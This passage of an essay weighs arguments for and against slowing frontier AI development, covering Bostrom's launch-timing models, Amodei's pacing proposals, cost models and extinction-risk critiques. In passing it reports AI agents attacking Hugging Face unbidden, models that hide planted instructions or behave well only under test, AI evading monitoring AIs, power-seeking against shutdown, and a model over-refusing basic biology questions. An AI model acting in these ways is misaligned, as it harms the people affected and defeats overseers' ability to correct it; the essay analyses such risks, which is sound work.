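Even a wonderful future can justify only so much haste. As life after the launch gets better, the acceptable risk rises toward (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + k) but never passes it. With a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk that halves every year, that ceiling is about 7 percent. Lab leaders who expect an extraordinary future have strong reasons to reach it sooner, but also strong reasons to avoid losing it through a failed launch.

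Most people are also more cautious than these averages imply. Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin if heads doubled the rest of their life and tails killed them. He models this by valuing x years of life, adjusted for discounting and quality, at x to the power 0.74, an exponent taken from health economics research. Doubling a person's remaining life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so they refuse the coin toss because it is worth only 0.84 times as much as the life they already have.

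If the risk that everyone dies starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the discount rate is 3 percent, and life is twice as good after the launch, this caution lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The risk at launch drops from about 25 percent to 21 percent, which is still high because the model assumes only mild risk aversion. Someone who would refuse a gamble with a 90 percent chance of doubling their remaining years and a 10 percent chance of death is much more cautious than that and would presumably wait longer.

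### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom then drops these models' assumptions that safety improves at a constant rate and that a launch is possible at any time. He divides the wait into the time before anyone has a working AGI and a deliberate pause between having one and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress only moderately before the system exists, because researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system, they can examine it directly, test safeguards on it and use its abilities to help with the research.

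He illustrates this with a schedule for how fast the risk falls once AGI is ready: at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent over the following year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk of an immediate launch would be 50 percent, and that risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best pause after that is 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to about 20 percent. If the risk had started at 20 percent, the best pause would be about nine months, and if it had started at 1 percent, no pause would be worthwhile.

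The best pause is often exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because the assumed schedule slows down at those points. Bostrom presents the schedule as an illustration and does not estimate it from data, so these durations should not be taken literally. The more robust conclusion is that if researchers learn most from a pause when they have the finished system, that is the best time to pause.

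The "swift to harbor" half of his slogan comes from also letting the decision-maker bring AGI forward. Suppose AGI is ten years away, with a starting extinction risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. If AGI arrives on schedule, the best plan is to launch after 11.3 years, at a risk of about 16 percent. If it could arrive today, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. The second plan launches AGI ten years earlier but raises the extinction risk by about ten percentage points.

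That trade depends on the high death rate and on the assumption that hurrying doesn't harm safety. In the model, the burst of progress after AGI arrives is just as large if people rushed to get there. But a rushed lab might have fewer trained safety researchers, worse tools and a system it understands less well. Bostrom thinks the arrival date of AGI may be hard to change by much, and that small changes in the length of the pause probably matter more than similar changes in that date. This makes the slogan's advice to be slow more useful to a lab than its advice to be swift.

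The sooner ordinary medicine improves, the weaker the case for hurrying to build AGI. If the death rate fell to 1/1400 as soon as AGI became available, without anyone having to deploy it, the best pause in the five-year example would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. In another of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that aging will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting 9.5 years does now (five years at the present rate and 45 at a tenth of it). However, Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall around the arrival of AGI, which would favor shorter pauses. His reason is that AI could spread bioweapons or help cause a war well before new treatments had passed their trials.

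With a fixed launch date, developers also can't adjust to what they learn before launch. In his last model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk could be any of seven equally likely values from 1 to 99 percent, so the average is 50 percent. Researchers run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. A pass would lower the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure would raise it to about 64 percent, so it makes sense to launch sooner after passes and later after failures.

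Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause before launch. In the scenario with AGI five years away and slow progress until then, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In a scenario with AGI available now, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk. Tests improve expected value by at most 3.6 percent, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that they are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. The tests must also be hard to fool, because a dangerous system that recognized a test and behaved well during it would pass more often than it does in the model.

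### Who gains from haste, and what a pause could cost

The best launch date differs from person to person. With the same risk as before, starting at 50 percent and falling by a tenth each year, the timing rule favors an immediate launch for someone with a life expectancy of five years and a wait of almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier. This leaves open whether it would be fair for their interests to set the date for everyone.

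He considers the opposing view that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. If that were right, longer lives would be a much weaker reason to hurry, and the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. He rejects this view, partly because it seems to confuse old age with the poor health that usually comes with it. He also cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 and over evidently valued their time even when they were ill. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

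Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In a reply to critics, he added that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, only as one component worth working out. Readers have still taken the paper as a call for speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes it as mostly in favor of rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The slogan makes this reading easy, but in many of the paper's tables the best option is to wait several years when the risk is high and safety work is progressing steadily.

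Much of the paper's practical case against slowing down is that a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. Development could move to less careful countries, or into military programs exempt from the rules. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A short pause might also become a permanent ban. Bostrom calls these dangers plausible but does not estimate how likely they are, so they can't simply be added to the deaths in his models.

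Bostrom is more favorable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. Many of the best pauses in his models last more than a year, so a lab that raced to AGI and planned to pause there would probably need its rivals to stop too.

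## The case for a slower pace from people who expect the same benefits

Bostrom's models support pausing once AGI exists. Several people who run or work for frontier labs want to slow down before then, although they expect about the same cures and abundance as people who want to move faster.

A wonderful future is a reason for caution as well as haste, so how much the extra time would improve safety matters more than how wonderful that future would be. Even if AI would prevent every death, a two-year delay would lose only about as many lives, in expectation, as 1.5 percentage points of extinction risk. Someone who thinks two years of work would cut that risk from 10 percent to 5 should therefore wait, for the sake of the same patients Andreessen has in mind.

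### What extra time would buy

Amodei thinks the pause that people proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because nobody had a good answer for what labs would do with it. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

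Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late. But researchers will probably learn even more from next year's models, so the same reasoning could justify delaying a slowdown every year until it was too late. Amodei needs a separate reason to act now, and he gives two in his September 2026 essay.

One argument for a slower pace is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The faster this goes, the less time researchers have between the first model worth studying and the first that could do irreparable harm. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic supports this concern, but it covers only one company and well-specified tasks.

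Amodei's other reason is an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out without being asked. The damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

He believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent the time on alignment. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants to use the technology. He doesn't estimate how much the risk would fall, so the reduction can't be compared with the deaths caused by delay.

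His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
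- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The last step looks hardest. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

### Choices and cosmic dice

In Part 2 of the essay, published in November, Amodei writes that the danger of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

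If Amodei is right, asking whether the benefits justify a given risk leaves out the most useful option, which is to delay launch and reduce the risk. Under Bostrom's simplest model, a lab facing a 20 percent chance of extinction should launch, because its only alternative is never to launch. If the lab could cut the risk to 2 percent with two years of work, doing so would be much better than either. The example does not show that two years would be enough. Critics who think the danger is much harder to remove, such as the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complain that Amodei asserts this point more than he argues for it.

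Amodei still rejects a halt. He does not want to give up the benefits or let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

He also defends Anthropic's place at the front of the field. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a lab adopts a responsible practice and others copy it. For example, he says, candidates who accept a job at Anthropic tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and those companies soon take more interest in it. The effect is stronger if Anthropic leads, but he concedes that leading also accelerates the field. So even a lab that wants the industry to slow down can have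 a reason to maintain its own pace.

He proposes legislation to ease that tension. It would center on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that complying with such a law should not protect companies from being sued for harm they carelessly cause. Liability gives a lab a reason to consider harm to people who aren't its customers.

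### The pacing letter and OpenAI

The phrase "pacing the frontier" was already the title of a letter that employees of AI companies published on July 28, 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the first 1,134 signatories. The software developer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

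The employees share the hopes of their companies' leaders. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes them as writing that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that this is not guaranteed. According to Fortune (2026), they also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

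The number of signatures doesn't show how many employees want labs to slow down now. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees asked for a way to coordinate in the future and did not call for a change of pace now. Someone who thinks labs are currently moving at the right speed could have signed.

People who build AI ask a government for help in slowing it down because a lab that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. Two labs might both prefer a slower race, but if only one slows down, it loses customers and staff, and the race continues. Each therefore keeps going, although both would accept a rule that bound them equally.

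OpenAI's leaders took a similar position to Amodei's. *Should we pace AI self improvement* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter from their official accounts, and that Sam Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." Pachocki went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had a shared set of safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). When Amodei's September essay appeared, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

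*Should we pace AI self improvement* breaks the letter's case into three claims: labs are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. Many opponents seem to disagree with the first claim. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that the progress these opponents call fast would be very fast by historical standards but "not all that fast". Someone who expects AI to improve at that rate without a slowdown will see slowing down as a loss of benefits. Someone who expects much faster improvement can support a slowdown and still end up with more progress than the opponent had hoped for.

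Extra time would be useful for more than safety research. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blogger who missed the chance to sign the letter expects enormous technological progress in a very short time and worries that it will strain an already fragile society. On this view, people need time to adapt, so a slower pace would be worthwhile even if every model did exactly what its developers intended.

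### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development depends on three abilities: building each new level of AI safely (safety progress), tracking and forecasting the danger (risk evaluation), and holding development back when safety requires it (capability restraint).

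Carlsmith argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that building the next one before that work is done could end humanity. AI systems can do much of the safety research, but they need time too. He says that people who admit survival might require a slowdown, but still reject one, are in effect planning to die if it does. This is a little unfair to those who think a slowdown would fail or cause a different disaster, but he takes their worries seriously later in the essay.

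He makes his strongest claim about what he calls "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow down if the evidence calls for it. Having this ability would lead to few deaths if nobody used it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that tests will show AI to be dangerous enough to need a two-year delay. Delaying in every case would lead to up to 124 million deaths (the worldwide total for two years), while delaying only when the tests call for it would lead to about 25 million on average. This difference depends on the tests revealing the danger in time.

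Carlsmith accepts that delay would mean a longer wait, both for people alive now who would benefit and for humanity to get whatever protection a safe superintelligence could offer against other threats. He still thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilization would slow down a great deal, but he has doubts about whether ours can.

The chips used for frontier AI come from a very specific supply chain that governments can control. Algorithms are much harder to monitor. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a given model every year, a hidden data center 30 times too small to train it today would be big enough in about five years. An agreement that relied on counting chips would weaken as research continued.

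Halting everyone's progress would also be easier than deciding when a lab may proceed. To decide that, international inspectors would have to judge whether a system was safe, which might mean sharing valuable algorithms with rival countries. A halt with no route to approval avoids this problem at first, but that judgment becomes urgent if some progress continues despite the halt.

Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power or give authoritarian regimes an advantage. A badly run slowdown might also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. These dangers are a reason to carefully design the mechanisms for slowing AI development, and they make the case for using those mechanisms weaker than the case for having them.

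### Could a slower pace be faster?

*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends pacing to people who want speed with the line "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." It adapts a saying popular with soldiers, "slow is smooth and smooth is fast," which means that people who don't rush make fewer mistakes and finish sooner.

A slower pace could bring AI's benefits sooner if haste caused setbacks longer than the time it saved. Fortune reports that Anthropic has already had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials grew concerned about its capabilities. Those interruptions were short, but a serious accident could lead to a longer one. If six months of extra care removed a one-in-four chance of a two-year shutdown, the careful route would take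 the same time on average as the hasty one. If it removed a one-in-two chance, the careful route would be six months faster on average. So a person who cares only about getting cures soon could favor a slower pace if they think a shutdown is likely enough.

Ravi Kumar S takes the opposing side in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026), an opinion piece for Time. He is the chief executive of Cognizant, which helps other businesses put AI to work, so he has a financial interest in the question. He told investors a month later that AI-related work was a "multibillion-dollar opportunity", according to *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026). Cognizant also has a new group that will install Anthropic's Claude for clients, according to *Cognizant Launches New AI Capability Group With 25,000 Professionals* (Rediff, 2026).

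Cognizant's financial interest is mixed. It can earn money by installing existing models even if labs improve them more slowly, and it now depends partly on a supplier whose chief executive is calling for a slower pace.

Supporters of a slower pace also have interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that bound every lab equally could preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to trusting Amodei with so much power over how to slow it.

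### What pacing would cost users

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) quantifies what users would give up. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. It defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control.

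Every month that a model exists carries some risk, and so does every step to a stronger one. Going slower adds months of risk without making the steps safer, so it helps only if the lab uses the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. A pause would waste that time if all the computing power went to customers.

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the first promise allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times (2^5.8 is about 57). If the lab devoted all its computing power to this research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The lab has at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. The regulator could keep both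 promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

One policy that can preserve these benefits is for a lab to first devote all its computing power to safety research, then follow its original development path up to a year late. The original plan used half of the lab's computers for research. Because the lab's computing power has quadrupled in that year, it can match that effort with one eighth of its computers and use the rest for safety.

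This policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Users lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services over five years. The risk comparison slightly understates the policy's advantage, because the 8 percent figure assumes less productive safety research than the 75 percent figure does.

However, the 13 percent average obscures a severe loss at the start, when customers would get nothing for two years. The loss looks small over five years because services in the model rapidly become more valuable. If computing power quadruples every year and value grows with its square root, value doubles every year, even without counting improvements in the AI models. The first two years then account for at most about a tenth of the five-year total. The average therefore understates the loss to a business that needs the service now, or to a patient who might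 have benefited from research done with it.

If safety research were as productive as in Gan's main estimate, the lab would need to spend only 7.5 months on safety first, and users would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

Most of the important inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not measurements.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
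| Length of development at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Time for a rival to catch up if the leader stopped | About a year | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Productivity of safety research | Danger halves every 2.9 months at full effort | Gan's fit to the group's judgments |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Past trend in AI training |

The case for the policy holds even if the risk is well below 75 percent. If every danger in the model were 50 times smaller, the policy would still cut the chance of catastrophe from about 2.7 percent to 0.2 percent. Even if loss of control killed everyone and AI would otherwise prevent every death, that reduction would outweigh a year's delay, which is equivalent to about 0.75 percentage points of risk.

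The productivity of safety research matters much more. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides. If it provided none, the extra year would delay the benefits and leave people exposed to existing models for longer, without making the next ones safer.

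## The case that the risk is understated

Suppose a lab leader puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and counts only the eight billion people alive today. The expected loss is then 400 million lives. Some critics think the chance is far higher than 5 percent. Others think extinction would be a greater loss than eight billion deaths, or that the estimate should also include harms that kill no one. Still others point out that the lab leader benefits from a low estimate.

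People often make these charges together, but each needs a separate reply. Proof that Amodei has a financial interest, for instance, does not establish whether the right figure is 5 percent or 50 percent.

### The chance of catastrophe

Research leaders at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in aggressively and soon. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) sets out the reasoning.

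The argument that the risk is understated starts from the claim that AI will surpass human ability. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing a match to the strongest. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

An AI that can carry out long projects has to keep working toward its goal when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish has no desires, but it finds a way around whatever its opponent does. For a system that pursues goals in the real world this way, people who want to correct it or switch it off are also obstacles, and money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal.

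None of this would matter if the AI had the goals its developers intended. MIRI thinks present methods cannot ensure that, because training acts on behavior and many different goals can produce the same behavior. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favored whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants and produced people who crave sugar and fat. Those cravings used to lead people to nutritious food, but now they also lead people to junk food.

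Finally, developers would have to make a superintelligence behave well on the first try. They improve today's models' behavior by correcting failures they observe, but a superintelligence's first serious failure might leave no one able to correct it.

The argument depends mostly on its last two steps, which are also the hardest to check. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment by Anthropic in which a model that had received secret instructions in training kept them hidden during evaluations, which shows that tests can miss a deceptive model. But the researchers had planted the instructions themselves, and the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. The comparison with evolution is also loose, because developers can inspect their results and change their methods, which has no equivalent in evolution.

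In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects that MIRI's argument assumes a machine with one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the human writing they learn from. But a superintelligence with many goals would still find power useful for nearly all of them, so having many motives doesn't by itself refute the argument. The argument would be seriously weakened if those motives included a reluctance to seize power that lasted as the model became more capable. Nobody has yet been able to test whether such a reluctance would last in a system much smarter than its testers.

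In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that companies can manage the risk from AI. He thinks the most likely disaster is an AI that evades the AIs monitoring it for long enough to make biological weapons or convince governments they are under nuclear attack. In his view, companies can make this less likely by spending more on monitoring and by delaying when a situation looks dangerous. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. He may be right, but three years is a short time to solve a problem that MIRI's researchers have worked on for two decades.

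Other estimates vary widely. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, gives about a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as saying that he would give governments a figure of 10 percent within 20 years but actually thinks the risk is more than 50 percent. All of these estimates are judgments, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency.

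### What follows for the benefits

Yudkowsky and Soares would love to see what an aligned superintelligence could do, and Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about AI as fast as possible. They dispute the claim that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky replies that it would, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people".

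Given his estimate of the risk, the arithmetic supports him on delay. If there is a 90 percent chance that AI kills everyone, a year's delay is only as bad as 0.075 percentage points of extinction risk, instead of 0.75. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 90 to 89.9 percent.

A 90 percent risk does not by itself defeat the case for launching, because Bostrom's now-or-never model favors launching at any risk below 97 percent. Yudkowsky rejects "now or never" as a false dichotomy. When waiting is an option, Bostrom's own formula favors long delays at this level of risk, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's position. If the risk starts at 90 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 15 years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, the best wait is about 26 years, after which the formula would favor launching despite a 69 percent chance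 of killing everyone, the kind of gamble Yudkowsky calls madness.

He also thinks sick people have better options. Ordinary research into gene therapy and cancer vaccines can continue without superintelligence, and narrow AI tools can speed it up. His other suggestion is to preserve the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. This option is much weaker, since nobody has revived a preserved human brain or knows how much of a person survives in one.

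### Is careful work enough?

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that the right choices can make the risk very small. Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence partly to set a good example, and that only makes sense if good engineering and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he calls the standard Anthropic is setting "woefully inadequate" and notes that, as Amodei admits, a company could set the same example from second place.

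A convenient belief can be true. The objection exposes a gap in Amodei's case, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. To fill the gap, Amodei would need to explain why methods that work on models weaker than their testers will keep working on models stronger than their testers. It would also help to know what test result would make Anthropic stop.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind several of Gan's inputs, disagrees with Amodei about how long a slowdown is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes for the group that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United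 States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race.

Using its own model, one group estimates that the measures now under discussion would delay dangerous capabilities by weeks or months. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones them by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Waiting periods, which bar a lab from using a new AI model to improve its successors until some time has passed, have a larger effect because the delay recurs with every generation.

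| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that labs apply the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

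In Gan's model, a one-year delay that prioritized safety research still left an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, which is not very small. On the same assumptions, each halving of the risk takes about five months of a lab's entire computing power, so reaching 1 percent would take roughly another 15 months. That is far less than the group's estimate of many years, but it assumes that every halving takes the same amount of computing. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, later halvings would take longer, and the group's estimate looks more reasonable.

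The other difficulty, Decker argues, is that if the leading companies stopped alone, their rivals would catch up and everyone would then take more risks. The group's fallback plan is meant to deal with this, but a failed negotiation would use up some of the lead that the plan relies on.

### What counts as a loss

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has unusually strong reasons to want AI to advance quickly. At 20, she learned that she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of several cancers. Amodei, who was then working on early cancer screening, became her mentor. She is now 35, and carriers of her mutation face a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by 40. Yet in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, 2026), she admits she hopes the next big model will be a disappointment.

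AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) reports that the professor would wait longer for medical gains if that gave society time to deal with effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance, war and people's sense of meaning. She does not expect AI to cure cancer soon enough to bet her life on it, and she thinks scientists have barely begun to use the AI they already have. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were all it did, but she worries about everything else it will do. Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic first blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions, for fear of bioweapons, which made it less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A couple of days later, a government order led Anthropic to suspend it.

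AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still cause the damage she describes. The argument has little to do with extinction, and a calculation that counts only deaths leaves this damage out.

Andreessen's manifesto implies that Pierson can accept a risk for herself but not for a patient who wants the cure now. Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer, concedes in Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* that if the technology really could cure cancer, anyone who stood in its way would in effect be letting people die. He therefore attacks the premise, as does Pierson, whose position would be much harder to defend if she shared Amodei's forecast. Yudkowsky raises the opposite concern about consent, saying that as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a chance at a cure.

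In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, the biology writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) thinks people most fear that AI will take away their agency and purpose, which no medical breakthrough would give back. That loss is hard to weigh against deaths, because someone who dies at 50 of a curable disease loses all their agency, while a billion people might each lose a little of theirs.

Counting future generations makes the loss from extinction larger still. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* counters that if AI systems replaced humanity, it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but the loss would not be astronomical because intelligence from Earth could still spread through the universe. This argument works only for readers who think a future full of AI systems would be worth roughly as much as one full of people.

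How much it matters whether future people count depends on the probability of extinction. At Irving's 50 percent, the expected loss among people now alive is about 4 billion, as many as die in 67 years at today's rate, so the case for caution doesn't depend on counting future generations. At 1 percent, the expected loss is about 83 million, little more than one year's deaths, and the case can depend on whether future people count.

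### Harms that are already here

Other critics think talk of utopia and extinction draws attention away from what AI companies are doing now. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), trace the ambition to build AGI to a family of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that, unlike a system built for a specific task, one that is supposed to do everything cannot be properly tested. They also argue that promising to benefit all humanity helps companies gather power and avoid accountability. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) compares the companies to colonial empires that take other people's data, labor, land and water in the name of progress. Her examples include Kenyan workers who read disturbing material for low pay so that OpenAI could filter it out.

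Those workers are neither customers nor shareholders, so even a lab that put a large weight on consumer surplus would leave them out. This omission seems to deserve more attention than the history of the ideas. An idea with ugly origins can still be right, and plenty of people want a cure for cancer without having heard of any of these ideologies.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction story as imposed by the AI industry. The industry has repeated it, but so has MIRI, which has no AI to sell and wants the industry to stop. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, concede that Amodei, Altman and Musk may back a slowdown for selfish reasons, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

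The two sets of critics want some of the same things. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, and Yudkowsky recommends narrow medical AI. The two groups are more likely to disagree about a slowdown that licensed a few companies to continue, since it might reduce the risk of extinction while concentrating power further.

### Who does the judging

Shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei repeated his medical forecast to investors. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timeline impossible. In a clip transcribed in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), Amodei adds that the company that gets the risks right will be the one society trusts to build the benefits.

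By that account, caution is good for business, so it is harder to treat Amodei's warnings as going against his own interest. Reece thinks this is the best justification he has seen for Anthropic's approach, but he suspects that too much gloom will make users distrust every AI company.

A lab's owners face the same risk of extinction as everyone else but also keep the profits, so even perfectly honest owners have a reason to accept more risk than the public would. Fear of AI does not reliably outweigh that reason. Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recalls that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* alarmed Elon Musk, who then set out to build AGI himself. Anthropic has also sped up while Amodei has called for slowing down, a contrast noted in the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown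 calls, group says* (2026).

Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes fails to do the right thing, and sometimes had no real choice.

The critics have interests as well. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent, and MIRI depends on donors who share its fears. Pierson's testimony is more persuasive because her conclusion goes against her own interest. None of this settles what the risk is, so the charge of self-interest works better as an argument about who should decide. Lifland expects bitter disputes if governments can block training runs and releases, but still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

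### Could development restart?

Because the probability is so uncertain, it matters which mistake people could undo. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that stopping AI too much is a far less serious mistake than stopping it too little. If the world halted AI and later found that it was safe, people could start again, since they are unlikely to forget something so useful. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She adds that she may be missing something.

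The dispute dates back to at least 2022, when Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, written for AI Impacts, listed the objection that people who never build powerful AI will die when the sun swallows the Earth.

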